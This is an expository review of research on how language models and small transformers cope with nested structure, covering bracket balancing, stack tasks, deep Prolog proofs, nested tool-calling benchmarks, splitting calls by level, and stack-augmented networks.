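Large models can fail on bracket strings short enough to check by eye. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether strings of round brackets were balanced, and had it answer without written reasoning. The model was right about all 2,046 strings of up to 10 characters, but it called an 11-character string balanced, although balanced strings always have even length.

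Sato calls the largest size at which a model makes no mistakes its zero-error horizon. This is a much stricter measure than a horizon at 50 per cent success. A model with 99.9 per cent accuracy would still misjudge two of the 2,046 shorter strings on average. One wrong answer at length 11 does not show how many of the other 2,047 strings of that length the model would get wrong. The horizon can change with the wording of the question, as Sato found when testing smaller models on multiplication.

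The test does not separate depth from length, because it includes every arrangement of brackets. A balanced string of 10 characters can be at most five levels deep. A counter would be enough for a single type of bracket, but GPT-5.2 was also unreliable at simpler counting. It made its first mistake on strings of five characters when it was asked whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd or even number of 1s.

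Written reasoning did not reliably correct the answer. In January 2026, Sato used OpenAI's web interface to try the same string several times on GPT-5.2-Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. That version also often called the string balanced.

Longer strings need written reasoning. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested how well a family of five older models does with it. DeepSeek made these models, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by training smaller models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers gave them strings of 2 to 500 brackets of three types, with 100 strings of each length, and asked whether each string was correctly nested. The models could write up to 75,000 tokens per answer. In other tasks, they had to add a list of numbers, find an item in a list, or decide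 whether a string had an odd number of 1s.

To describe the decline in accuracy, the researchers fitted the curve

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) e^(−n/ν)

where n is the length of the problem, p₀ is the accuracy at length zero and p∞ is the level at which accuracy settles on very long problems. The number ν sets how quickly accuracy falls. Every time the length grows by ν, the remaining distance to the final level shrinks to about 37 per cent of what it was.

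Apart from its final level, this is the curve that the compounding rule predicts if every item in the input takes one step. It fits the addition results well, with ν rising from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. If each number counts as one step, these values correspond to accuracies of 96.3 and 99.7 per cent per number. But Laber and colleagues chose an exponential curve in advance, so the fit is only weak evidence that errors compound in this way.

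For brackets, model size made less difference than the overall trend suggests. The version of the curve that best predicted the results has a separate final level for each model. In this version, doubling the number of parameters increased ν by only about 5 per cent at DeepSeek's recommended sampling setting, and the uncertainty range included zero. At two other settings, the increase was about 20 per cent.

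The models differed more in how they failed. On long strings, the larger ones settled near 50 correct answers out of 100, as they would by guessing. The smaller ones settled near zero because they often gave no answer. The larger models therefore scored higher on the longest strings even though they were no better at matching brackets there. They also didn't need fewer tokens for the strings they got right.

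Length and depth rise together in this test. The program that produced the strings chose an opening bracket 60 per cent of the time until it had placed all the opening brackets, which make up half of a correct string. The deepest point of a typical string is therefore about a sixth of its length, or around 80 levels for a string of 500 brackets. Each incorrect string was a correct string with one bracket missing. A model could have spotted these by their odd number of brackets, but Laber and colleagues found evidence that the models did not use this shortcut.

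### Stack operations and stack machines

Reasoning models do much better when the question states the stack operations explicitly. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DSR-Bench, a collection of tests that includes questions about stacks. In these, the model is given a sequence of 5 to 30 operations that add or remove items and has to say what the stack contains at the end. GPT-5 (set to medium reasoning), Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini each answered every stack question correctly in all three runs.

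This is strong evidence that the models can follow the rule that the last item in is the first one out. Written reasoning probably explains much of their success, since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 99 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 only 41. But it was neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99 per cent without being a reasoning model, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored 12.

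A sequence of 30 operations can put at most 30 items on the stack, and random additions and removals would usually leave far fewer. The labels also make the task easier than reading a bracket string, where the model has to work out for itself what each symbol does and whether it matches. GPT-5 scored only 52 per cent on priority queues, which change the rule slightly so that the most important item leaves first instead of the most recent one.

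The same model did very badly on a different test of machines with stacks. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChomskyBench, a set of 115 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts formal languages by the kind of machine that can recognise them, from machines with fixed memory, through machines with a stack, to Turing machines. Models have to follow such a machine by hand and report details such as how many steps it took and the state in which it stopped.

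GPT-5 got only two of the 29 tasks for deterministic stack machines fully correct (6.9 per cent). OpenAI's o3, the best model overall, got 20.7 per cent of these tasks and 27.8 per cent of the whole collection fully correct.

Part of the explanation is that a model gets no credit for a task unless it gets every part right. GPT-5 answered 46 per cent of the parts of the stack tasks correctly. If it had that chance on each part independently, it would get full credit on a three-part task about 10 per cent of the time and on a four-part task about 4 per cent of the time.

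The tasks themselves may be another reason. In Dong and colleagues' worked example, a machine checks whether a string is a palindrome. Its rules list two actions for the same state and symbol, and the model has to work out from short comments when each one applies. Any tasks like this would test how a model interprets ambiguous instructions as well as whether it can carry them out.

Accuracy in Dong and colleagues' results does not fall steadily from the simplest class of language to the most complex, although they conclude that it does. GPT-5 did worst on the simpler stack tasks and scored 21.7 per cent on the Turing machine tasks. The decline with longer inputs is clearer. The researchers name deep recursion as one of the main causes of failure, but they base this on reading individual errors, not on a comparison in which only depth changes.

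Extra reasoning also brought mixed results. When DeepSeek-V3.1 reasoned at length, its average over all the tasks rose from 12.5 to 13.9 per cent, but its score on the simpler stack tasks fell from 18.3 to 13.8 per cent. With 32 attempts at each of these simpler tasks, it solved 46.2 per cent of them at least once, though someone would still have to identify the correct attempt.

### Deductions up to 22 levels deep

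Proofs nest in the same way as function calls. Prolog, a programming language for logic, has rules such as

```
p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X).
```

which means that p holds for X and Y if q holds for Y and X and s holds for X. To prove `p(o1,o2)`, a model first has to prove `q(o2,o1)`, which may depend on further rules, and then come back to `s(o1)`. Each unfinished goal stays open until the model has proved the goals inside it.

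In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested eight reasoning models on such proofs. They generated 100 programs for each even depth from 0 to 22. Each program came with one provable query and one that was unprovable because a single fact was missing or changed, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Each goal had only one rule, so the models never had to choose between routes, and an ordinary Prolog interpreter solved even the largest programs in about half a second.

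All the models were almost perfect on shallow proofs, but the accuracy of most dropped sharply after depth 10 and approached chance. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 until depth 12, then fell steeply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 did best and stayed highly accurate until depth 16, but fell to 67 per cent at depth 20. OpenAI and Anthropic now have stronger models than these two.

Most of the errors were provable queries judged unprovable, and several models answered "unprovable" more often as proofs got deeper. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries and correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. It identified the missing fact in only 11 per cent of those correct rejections.

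Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models were in effect giving up, and most models' reasoning did stop getting longer as the proofs got deeper. But compounding errors would produce the same pattern of answers. To prove a query, a model must find every fact the proof needs, so missing one can make it wrongly reject a provable query. On an unprovable query, a model that misses a fact still answers correctly, despite the flawed reasoning.

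Branching makes this worse. A rule usually has two or more conditions, so a proof branches at each level, and every rule and fact in the program is necessary. The median program grew from about 2,500 tokens at depth 10 to 62,000 at depth 22. By the compounding rule, a model would need an error rate about 24 times lower to be as reliable at depth 22 as at depth 10.

Limits on reasoning length may also have lowered the scores. Most models could write at most 64,000 tokens, and copying out a program of depth 22 once would have used nearly all of them. The Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10. The same problem affects other tests. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on counting problems falls when one choice depends on another, such as arranging books after selecting them, but it allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer.

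In the main Prolog test, deeper proofs came with longer programs, so either depth or length could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a second test with four open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. They generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about goals at different depths within the same program, which kept the length constant. The table compares the four models' average accuracy in both tests.

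| Depth | Accuracy, growing programs | Median tokens | Accuracy, same programs | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% | 2,604 |

At depth 0, where the model only has to check whether the program contains a given fact, the longer text lowered accuracy by almost 14 percentage points. With the length fixed, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered it by another 17 points. Length and depth therefore had about equal effects at these sizes.

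The second column of scores still mixes depth with the number of steps, because a deeper goal in the same program also has more goals beneath it. A single-chain proof 10 levels deep could use only 10 rules, while a heavily branching proof of the same depth could use hundreds. Comparing deep chains with shallow, branching proofs that use the same number of rules would show whether keeping track of unfinished goals is itself hard, or whether models fail on deep proofs mainly because they have more steps to get wrong.

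## Nested tool calls answered at once or level by level

An agent system can split a task so that each request to the model covers only part of the nesting, which reduces both the unfinished goals and the steps that the model handles at once. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Yuyang Zhang and colleagues tested how much this helps.

### One answer or three

In their test, the model sees a list of one-line Python functions and has to give the value of a nested call, such as `bell(4)`. Written as formulas, the functions behind this call are:

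```
lamp(x) = x + 2
door(x) = lamp(x) + 3
bell(x) = door(x) + 1
```

They form a chain of depth 3. In the single-call version, the model gets one request and has to answer 10 immediately, without first writing that `lamp(4)` is 6 or `door(4)` is 9. In the level-by-level version, a program starts with the innermost function and makes three separate requests:

| Request | What the model sees | Question | Correct answer |
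|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all three functions | `lamp(4)` | 6 |
| 2 | the value 6 in place of `lamp` | `door(4)` | 9 |
| 3 | the value 9 in place of `door` | `bell(4)` | 10 |

Only the last answer counts. The program determines where to split the problem and keeps track of which functions have not yet returned, as a stack would, so the model does one addition at a time. A model that has to choose its own subcalls can also make mistakes in those choices.

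Deeper chains would normally make the prompt longer, so Zhang and colleagues kept every list at 26 lines. Each list had the functions in the chain, two unrelated functions, and comment lines to fill the rest. The models could write at most eight tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. The first whole number in the output counted as the answer. The test covered eleven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and used 200 questions at each of 12 depths from 1 to 24.

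In a single call, the models answered 88 to 100 per cent of questions correctly at depth 1. No model exceeded 52 per cent at depth 4, or 15 per cent at depth 8. Even 15 per cent is no better than an informed guess. Each function adds 1, 2 or 3, so if these are equally likely, always adding 16 to the input would be right about 17 per cent of the time at depth 8.

Splitting helped eight of the eleven models a great deal:

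| Models | Depth | Single call | One level per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Qwen, Phi and Mistral models | 8 | 1–15% | 43–99% |
| Three OLMo-2 models | 2 | 43–72% | 37–59% |
| Three OLMo-2 models | 8 | 0–3% | 4–6% |

If errors compound in the usual way, the eight models must have got between 90 and 99.9 per cent of individual levels right. Mistral Small, one of the eight, still answered 70 per cent of questions correctly at depth 24.

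The OLMo-2 models did slightly worse at depth 2 when the question was split into two requests. They could do the arithmetic, since they answered at least 88 per cent of the depth-1 questions correctly. If the first request was about as reliable as that, the second succeeded at most about two-thirds of the time. The second list has a number where the first had a function, so these models may have had trouble using a returned value.

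### How much of the failure is due to nesting

A single call could fail because the model cannot trace the functions from `bell` to `lamp`, or because it cannot add that many numbers without writing anything down. Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed the chain as `bell(4) -> door(4) -> lamp(4)`, so the model did not have to trace it. This changed single-call accuracy by no more than 9 percentage points on average, so tracing the chain was probably not the main difficulty. In a task with no nesting, Sinha and colleagues likewise found that even very large models could reliably add only about six numbers without written reasoning.

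The order of the functions does not affect the result either, because they all add, so a model could find the relevant constants and sum them in any order. If some functions multiplied instead, the model would have to apply them in their nested order. Asking the model for a plain sum of the same numbers would show how much of the loss comes from arithmetic alone.

### Why larger chunks did worse

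A model's single-call depth is the deepest nesting it resolves in one call at a stated success rate. At 80 per cent success, this depth was 3 for the largest Qwen2.5 model, 2 for Phi-4, Mistral Small and one Qwen3 model, and 1 for the other seven. Zhang and colleagues estimated these depths on separate questions, then used them to choose how many levels to put in each call.

For the four models that could handle more than one level, this reduced the number of calls at depth 8 from eight to three or four. It also reduced the accuracy of all four, from 43–99 per cent to 24–51 per cent. Making fewer calls can lower accuracy if each call becomes much more likely to fail. Eight calls that each succeed 99 per cent of the time all succeed with probability 0.99⁸, or 92 per cent, but four calls that each succeed 80 per cent of the time all succeed with probability 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent.

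In general, handling two levels in one call is more accurate than using a separate call for each level only if the single call's success rate, q, is higher than p², where p is the success rate for one level. If p is 99 per cent, q must be above 98 per cent, so an 80 per cent threshold is far too low for choosing chunk size. With a stricter threshold, larger chunks could save calls without losing accuracy.

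The lowest score, 24 per cent, is below what even four calls would produce if each were correct 80 per cent of the time. Later calls were probably less reliable than the questions used to set the threshold, perhaps because they start from a returned value.

### Small models trained to a known depth

Nobody outside the companies that train large models knows how much deep nesting the models have seen in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 120 small transformers on artificial plans whose depth they controlled. A plan with four nested subgoals looks like this:

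```
( a ( b ( c ( d ) d ) c ) b ) a
```

Each letter gives the type of subgoal that a bracket opens or closes. At every closing bracket, the model has to predict the type, which is the same task as choosing the right closing bracket in a Dyck language. The plans in training and testing had 48 subgoals of eight types and were 194 tokens long, whatever their depth. A plan counted as solved only if the model got all 48 closing types right.

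Four network designs had 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers, and a fifth had two very wide layers and about as many parameters as the 12-layer network. Each design came in two versions with different position codes. Each version was trained on plans up to depth 2, 4, 6 or 8, with three runs per combination. For the runs that learned their training depths, the table gives the depth at which single-call success was 50 per cent.

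| Greatest depth in training | Single-call depth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4–5 |
| 6 | 6–9 |
| 8 | 9–12 |

The depth that a model could handle followed the depth of its training plans. Layer count, width and position code made no systematic difference.

Splitting worked almost perfectly here. With at most two levels per call, the plan above becomes three shorter ones:

```
( a ( b ) b ) a
( b ( c ) c ) b
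( c ( d ) d ) c
```

In the first, `b` is an empty placeholder, and its contents follow in the second. In 114 of the 120 runs, splitting solved on average at least 98.7 per cent of the plans that were too deep for the model to handle in a single call, while a single call solved at most 4 per cent. The deepest plans had 40 levels. The other six runs all used the wide two-layer design with one of the position codes. Five of them could handle only one level per call, so there was no useful way to split their plans.

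Larger chunks did not cause the problem they caused for the language models, because these networks were usually reliable at every depth they had trained on. Models trained to depth 8 needed about 4.5 calls for each of the deeper plans, compared with 20.8 for models trained to depth 2. The calls also did not depend on each other's answers.

### A limit that the theory assumes

These results do not fit well with the theory in the same work, in which the number of layers limits the depth that one forward pass can resolve. The theory gives a minimum error rate:

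error rate ≥ (1 − 1/V) · P(depth > αL) − ε

Here V is the vocabulary size, L is the number of layers, P is the share of problems deeper than αL, and ε is a small allowance for approximation. The constant α is the number of levels each layer can add, and may depend on the task and the numerical precision. Because V is usually large, the formula means that a model fails on nearly every problem with more than α levels per layer.

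Zhang and colleagues state that limit as an assumption: no transformer with L layers does better than guessing on problems deeper than αL. The proof then averages this error rate over all problems. It does not show why a transformer would fail beyond that depth, or what α is.

Zhang and colleagues motivate the assumption with Hahn's theorem and the result that a single forward pass can compute only functions in TC0, but neither implies it. Hahn's theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit and gives no number of levels per layer. Matching brackets is itself in TC0, and Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction finds the correct closing bracket for any depth limit if its numbers are precise enough. More levels therefore do not always require more layers for this task.

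Results from the small models also show that layer count did not limit the 12-layer models. Two-layer models trained to depth 8 could handle at least nine levels, so α would have to be at least 4.5. By the same formula, a 12-layer model would have a limit of at least 54 levels, but none got past 12 in one call. Layer count could still impose a much higher limit, but these models were nowhere near it.

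The work's main experiment, on a number puzzle called Countdown, also provides little support. All 54 transformers scored below a curve that represents the limit for each layer count, but Zhang and colleagues had fitted the curve to those same models. The best accuracies with 12, 24 and 48 layers differed by less than one percentage point.

### Planning a whole sequence of tool calls

With realistic tools, a model also has to choose the right functions and connect each output to the right input. NESTFUL, the benchmark with the poster problem, has 1,861 such tasks. Basu and colleagues took 1,415 from a collection of maths word problems and generated the other 446 from Python functions. Each prompt includes the necessary tools and some irrelevant ones. The main score is the win rate, the share of tasks for which the model's calls run and produce the right answer.

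Of the 19 models in the original test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did best, with win rates of 60 per cent. They matched the whole reference sequence in only 28 and 29 per cent of tasks, partly because a different sequence can also give the right answer. When one call simply fed another, the best models succeeded about 75 per cent of the time. Their win rates dropped sharply when the longest chain had two or more such links, or when two calls fed a third.

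This drop may have causes other than depth. The maths problems need 5.1 calls on average and the Python tasks 2.1, so nearly all the Python tasks must consist of two calls. Shallow tasks therefore come mostly from the Python set and deep ones from the maths problems. The two sources also differ in wording. The instructions in one Python task are to sort a list and then divide it in two, while in the poster problem the model has to work out that it needs a square root.

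Basu and colleagues also let some models make one call at a time and see its result before choosing the next, a method called ReAct. This resembles the level-by-level version of the `bell` test, except that the model decides what to do next. The table gives the win rates.

| Model | Whole plan, one example | Whole plan, three examples | One call at a time, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer2.0-7b | 16% | 25% | 7% |
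| Mixtral-8x22B | 7% | 23% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 60% | 46% |

Making one call at a time with ReAct helped Mixtral a lot, but DeepSeek-V3 gained more from two extra examples in the prompt. Many errors involved the labels that pass results between calls. Models can learn to use these labels from examples, and ReAct does not require them. The models also sometimes worked out a result themselves instead of calling the tool. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of making calls one at a time.

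### Different shapes with the same number of calls

NesTools has 1,000 tasks, of which 830 contain nested calls. Han and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write sets of Python functions along with a program that calls them, because language models have seen far more nested code than nested tool calls. GPT-4 then rewrote the task descriptions, and human annotators checked the results. The tools do not run, so models plan the whole sequence in advance and write placeholders for each call's output.

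Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 22 models, got every tool, every input and the order right in only 26.8 per cent of tasks, and GPT-4o did so in 25.9 per cent. GPT-4o scored 85.7 out of 100 for choosing tools but 71.3 for filling in inputs that come from other tools. Both scores penalize missing and unnecessary items.

All the models that Han and colleagues compared by depth scored lower on deeper tasks. But the score in that comparison measures only the choice of tools, and deeper tasks need more tools. Deeper tasks also have more wrong options, because Han and colleagues added five similar tools for each correct one. Scores could therefore fall with depth even if the models understood the nesting.

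A comparison of tasks with three calls is more informative. Listed from highest average score to lowest, the shapes were:

| Shape | Depth | Links between calls |
|---|---|---|
| Call 1 feeds calls 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Calls 1 and 2 both feed call 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Call 1 feeds call 2, which feeds call 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The same chain, with call 1 also feeding call 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among tasks with the same number of calls, deeper ones were harder, and so were those with an extra link at the same depth. This is better evidence that dependencies themselves cause difficulty, though tasks with different structures may also differ in subject matter and wording.

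When Han and colleagues removed words such as "then" and "after that" from the task descriptions, the smallest Llama 3.1 model's score for putting tools in order fell from 47.3 to 41.0. Qwen2-7B usually failed to identify inputs that should come from an earlier call to another tool. The Llama model more often identified them but then chose the wrong result.

### Repeating the layers before each token

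In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò tested whether looped models, which run the same layers several times per token, make better tool calls. Their main looped models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, repeat their layers up to four times. The researchers trained these and several ordinary models on the same set of tool-calling examples. The table gives some of the win rates on NESTFUL.

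| Model | Training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | same examples | 19.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B | same examples | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | same examples | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | same examples | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | developer's own | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | developer's own | 34.5% |

Ouro-2.6B did better than a Qwen model with three times as many parameters. The large gap between the two versions of Qwen3-4B shows that the shared training worked poorly for Qwen, so comparing only models that received it exaggerates the benefit of looping. The Ouro models' original training also differed from that of the others.

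Changing only the number of repetitions avoids these problems. On 500 of the tasks, the win rates of both Ouro models rose with the number of repetitions. In one task, Ouro-1.4B had to turn a list into a string and then tidy the string. After one repetition, it called a nonexistent function and left out the second call. After two, it included the second call but still had the wrong function for the first. After three, both calls and the link between them were correct.

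Some of these errors had nothing to do with nesting. Looping also helped on another benchmark with several independent calls, where no call needs the result of another. A Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one after its original training remained much weaker on NESTFUL than the Ouro models. As with the small transformers trained on plans, additional layers of computation seem to help only if training teaches the model to use them.

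### Newer scores on NESTFUL

*TIER* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 75 per cent with three examples in the prompt, beating the previous best, GPT-4o's 60 per cent. The training rewards the model for what its calls produce when they run, not for copying one reference sequence. Models trained to copy reference sequences scored close to zero on these tasks, though they were good at single calls.

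Some kinds of training can leave small models almost unable to nest calls. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), two small models matched the full reference sequence in 0.0 and 0.1 per cent of NESTFUL tasks. Every model in the study rarely passed one call's result to the next. The researchers attribute this to their simulated training environment, where models learned to refer back to identifiers and addresses but never to computed values.

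Another approach divides the work among several copies of a small model. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of Qwen3-8B plans the calls, another fills in the inputs, and a third checks each result and can trigger a new plan. Every tool also has its own copy, which turns a plain-language request into a correctly formatted call. On average over five benchmarks, including NESTFUL, the system scored 6 per cent higher than GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of those benchmarks test other aspects of tool use, so the average is weak evidence of how well the system handles nesting.

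### Chains that are only long

A long sequence of tool calls doesn't have to leave earlier steps unfinished. In the tests in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), each tool takes a number and returns a new one, and the model picks the next tool according to whether the new number is odd or even. Each call depends on the one before, but the latest number is enough to choose and run the next tool, so the task doesn't require a stack.

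Errors still built up. In tasks with six calls, Llama 3.1 8B got 57 per cent of its calls right when all the earlier calls were correct, but only 18 per cent when it had to continue from its own calls. Most of the additional errors were carried over from earlier calls. When Noorain and colleagues instead checked whether each call continued correctly from the number the model actually had, an earlier mistake lowered accuracy by only about 15 per cent.

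Length caused no errors when the steps were easy enough. Two Llama models made no mistakes in a version where the prompt gave the order of the tools and the model only had to copy each number. Qwen3.6-27B made none in 298 steps of the harder version.

More recent models can fail on long calculations that have hardly any nesting. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models part of a logical formula and asked for the next term. To find that term, a model has to work out the combined effect of all the known terms on 32 examples and remove that effect. Koplow and colleagues call the number of known terms the depth, but the terms can be combined in any order, so they form a flat list.

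With high reasoning effort and 15 known terms, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 solved all 10 problems and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved six. With 127 terms, each solved only 3 of 100. When they could write and run code, Sol solved all 50 problems and Opus solved 49. Running the code was essential. When Koplow and colleagues let two smaller models keep a program that had just worked but stopped them from running it, their accuracy on the next problem was close to chance.

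The test generator in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) has separate settings for the number of calls, the depth of their dependencies, and the number of irrelevant functions. The first two settings could be used to test long chains separately from deep ones. The generator creates new functions for every test, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training.

### Quotes inside quotes

Tool calls can also contain nested syntax, even if no call needs another's result. An agent might ask one command-line shell to start a second, which starts a third, which prints a word:

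```
bash -c "bash -c \"echo \\\"hi\\\"\""
```

Each shell removes one layer of quotation marks and backslashes before passing on the rest. The model has to write the right number of backslashes for every layer, much as it has to close brackets in the right order, but it doesn't have to calculate any intermediate values.

*QuoteBench* (2026) tests this with 56 tasks. When commands had to pass through a nested layer of quoting, success ranged from 14.3 to 91.1 per cent, depending on the model and its settings. Most of the difficulty came from how the models had to send the commands. When they used their ordinary tool-calling interface instead, their scores ranged from 10 points lower to 2.6 points higher than when the commands ran directly. Every model lost less this way than with nested quoting.

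## Adding an explicit stack inside or around the model

In the `bell` test, a program acted as the stack by tracking the unfinished functions. A stack can also be built into the network itself, which researchers first tried with recurrent networks in the early 1990s.

### Half a push, half a pop

Training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error. This is difficult with an ordinary stack, because each operation is either a push or a pop, and a small change in the weights usually leaves that choice the same. A differentiable stack performs every operation at once and averages the results. The network sets each operation's share of the average, and these shares can change smoothly.

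Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, attached such a stack to small recurrent networks. It has only two operations. If the push has weight p and the new item is v, the top of the stack becomes

p · v + (1 − p) · (old second item)

Each lower item becomes p times the item that was above it plus 1 − p times the item that was below it. Suppose 0.8 is on top, 0.3 is below it, and the network is about to push 0.5:

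| Operation | Top | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure push | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Pure pop | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% push, 10% pop | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

The mixture is close to a push, but all three values are slightly off, and further mixtures would distort them more. To handle long strings, the network has to learn almost pure operations. At each token, it combines the top item with its hidden state and the token, then uses the result to choose the next operation and the value to push.

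The networks trained on strings of 2 to 50 brackets, then had to predict every legal next bracket in strings of 52 to 100 brackets, which also nested more deeply. The table shows the percentage of these longer strings for which a network got every prediction right, as a median over ten runs.

| Network | Dyck-2 | Dyck-3 | Dyck-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
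| Simple network with stack | 100 | 100 | 99.99 |
| LSTM with stack | 98.25 | 61.54 | 99.18 |

Adding the stack made a large difference, though carefully tuned LSTMs, like those of Bhattamishra and colleagues, do much better on Dyck-2 than the plain LSTMs here.

Networks with a stack did not always learn to use it. On Dyck-3, the simple network with a stack was perfect in eight runs and failed almost completely in the other two. On Dyck-6, no network got more than 60.38 per cent right until Suzgun and colleagues enlarged the hidden state from 8 to 12 units and let each stack item hold five numbers instead of one.

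Larger stack items also helped with palindromes, in which the second half of a string repeats the first half backwards. Only three of 90 runs succeeded with one number per item, while networks with five numbers per item learned the task almost perfectly. Yet many networks with one number per item had learned a version in which the second half used different letters, so one number per item was enough to store the string. The larger items seem to have made the solution easier to find in training.

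### A stack made of attention

A transformer already keeps a vector for every token, so its stack only needs to point to the right one. Li, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Transformer with Stack Attention*, gave each layer a set of attention weights that represent how likely each token is to be the stack top. There are three operations:

- A push puts all the weight on the current token.
- A no-operation keeps the previous weights.
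- A pop restores the weights from just before the current top arrived.

The new weights are the average of the three results, using shares that the network chooses. In symbols, if αᵢ is the set of weights at position i, the result of a pop is the sum of αᵢ₋₁(j) · αⱼ₋₁ over all earlier positions j. Here is what happens on `([])` if the network is unsure about the first closing bracket:

| Token | Operation | Weight on start token | Weight on `(` | Weight on `[` | Weight on `]` |
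|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | push | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `[` | push | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `]` | 80% pop, 10% no-operation, 10% push | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| `)` | pop | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

At the end, the stack should be empty and all the weight should be on the start token, but 20 per cent is on brackets that have already closed, even though the last operation was a pure pop.

Li and colleagues tested this design on four tasks that a deterministic machine with a stack can solve. They trained the models on inputs of up to 40 symbols, and the table shows the models' percentage accuracy on inputs of 41 to 100 symbols.

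| Task | Transformer | Transformer with stack | Recurrent network | Recurrent network with stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 54.8 | 100 | 81.0 | 100 |
| Carry out pushes and pops | 50.4 | 93.1 | 73.2 | 100 |
| Evaluate nested arithmetic | 30.1 | 34.3 | 75.8 | 91.0 |
| Solve an equation | 20.0 | 29.8 | 56.7 | 89.9 |

The first two tasks only require retrieving stored symbols in the right order. The last two also require arithmetic modulo 5, in which numbers start again from 0 after 4, so `(1+2)·3` equals 4. Li and colleagues suspect that this cyclic counting is the obstacle. Transformers with hard attention and no position codes cannot count cyclically in general, and the researchers conjecture that they still cannot with the stack added.

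Another possible reason is that each stack attention layer selects all its operations before it reads anything from its stack. The model therefore cannot pop a partial result, update it and push it back within one layer, so a deeply nested expression may need more layers than the five these models had. A recurrent network can update a partial result because the item on top of the stack feeds into the next hidden state. The network can then add a number to that item and push the sum.

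Stack attention also loses parallel training, one of the transformer's main advantages. Each position's weights depend on the weights at earlier positions, so the layer has to process the tokens in order, which slows training. It could compute all the weights in advance only if the training data specified every push and pop.

On ordinary text, the benefit was uneven. Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The stack improved three of four results for models trained from scratch on two small English collections. When they added it to pretrained models and trained these further, all four results got worse. GPT-2's perplexity on one collection rose from 21.26 to 32.36.

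DuSell and Chiang had already tried a more powerful version, a nondeterministic stack, in *Stack Attention* (2023). This stack can follow several possible sequences of pushes and pops at once, which helps when a string has more than one possible structure. It outperformed the standard transformer on context-free languages and lowered perplexity on a language-modelling benchmark. Li and colleagues' version needs less memory but follows only one blended sequence.

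### Suspended and active contexts

Since 2025, several groups have put the stack in the software around the model, which requires no new layers and does not slow down training. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026), each item on the stack is a whole context, the text that the model reads and adds to. The model controls the stack by writing one of two commands. A call suspends the current context and starts a new one for a subproblem. A return deletes the current context and adds only its answer to the context below it.

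One of their training puzzles asks whether a group of scientists can decide who joins a project without breaking any rules. Two rules require Alice and Carol to make the same choice, while two others require exactly one of them to join. The puzzle therefore has no solution, but the model has to establish this by trying the possibilities:

| Step | Suspended contexts | Active context | Next command |
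|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no choices yet | call: Alice joins |
| 2 | no choices yet | Alice joins | call: Carol joins too |
| 3 | no choices yet; Alice joins | Alice and Carol join | return: no |
| 4 | no choices yet | Alice joins; with Carol: no | return: no |
| 5 | none | no choices yet; with Alice: no | call: Alice stays out |

At step 4, the model does not need to try leaving Carol out, because the first two rules already exclude this. Leaving Alice out also leads to a contradiction, so the first context returns "no".

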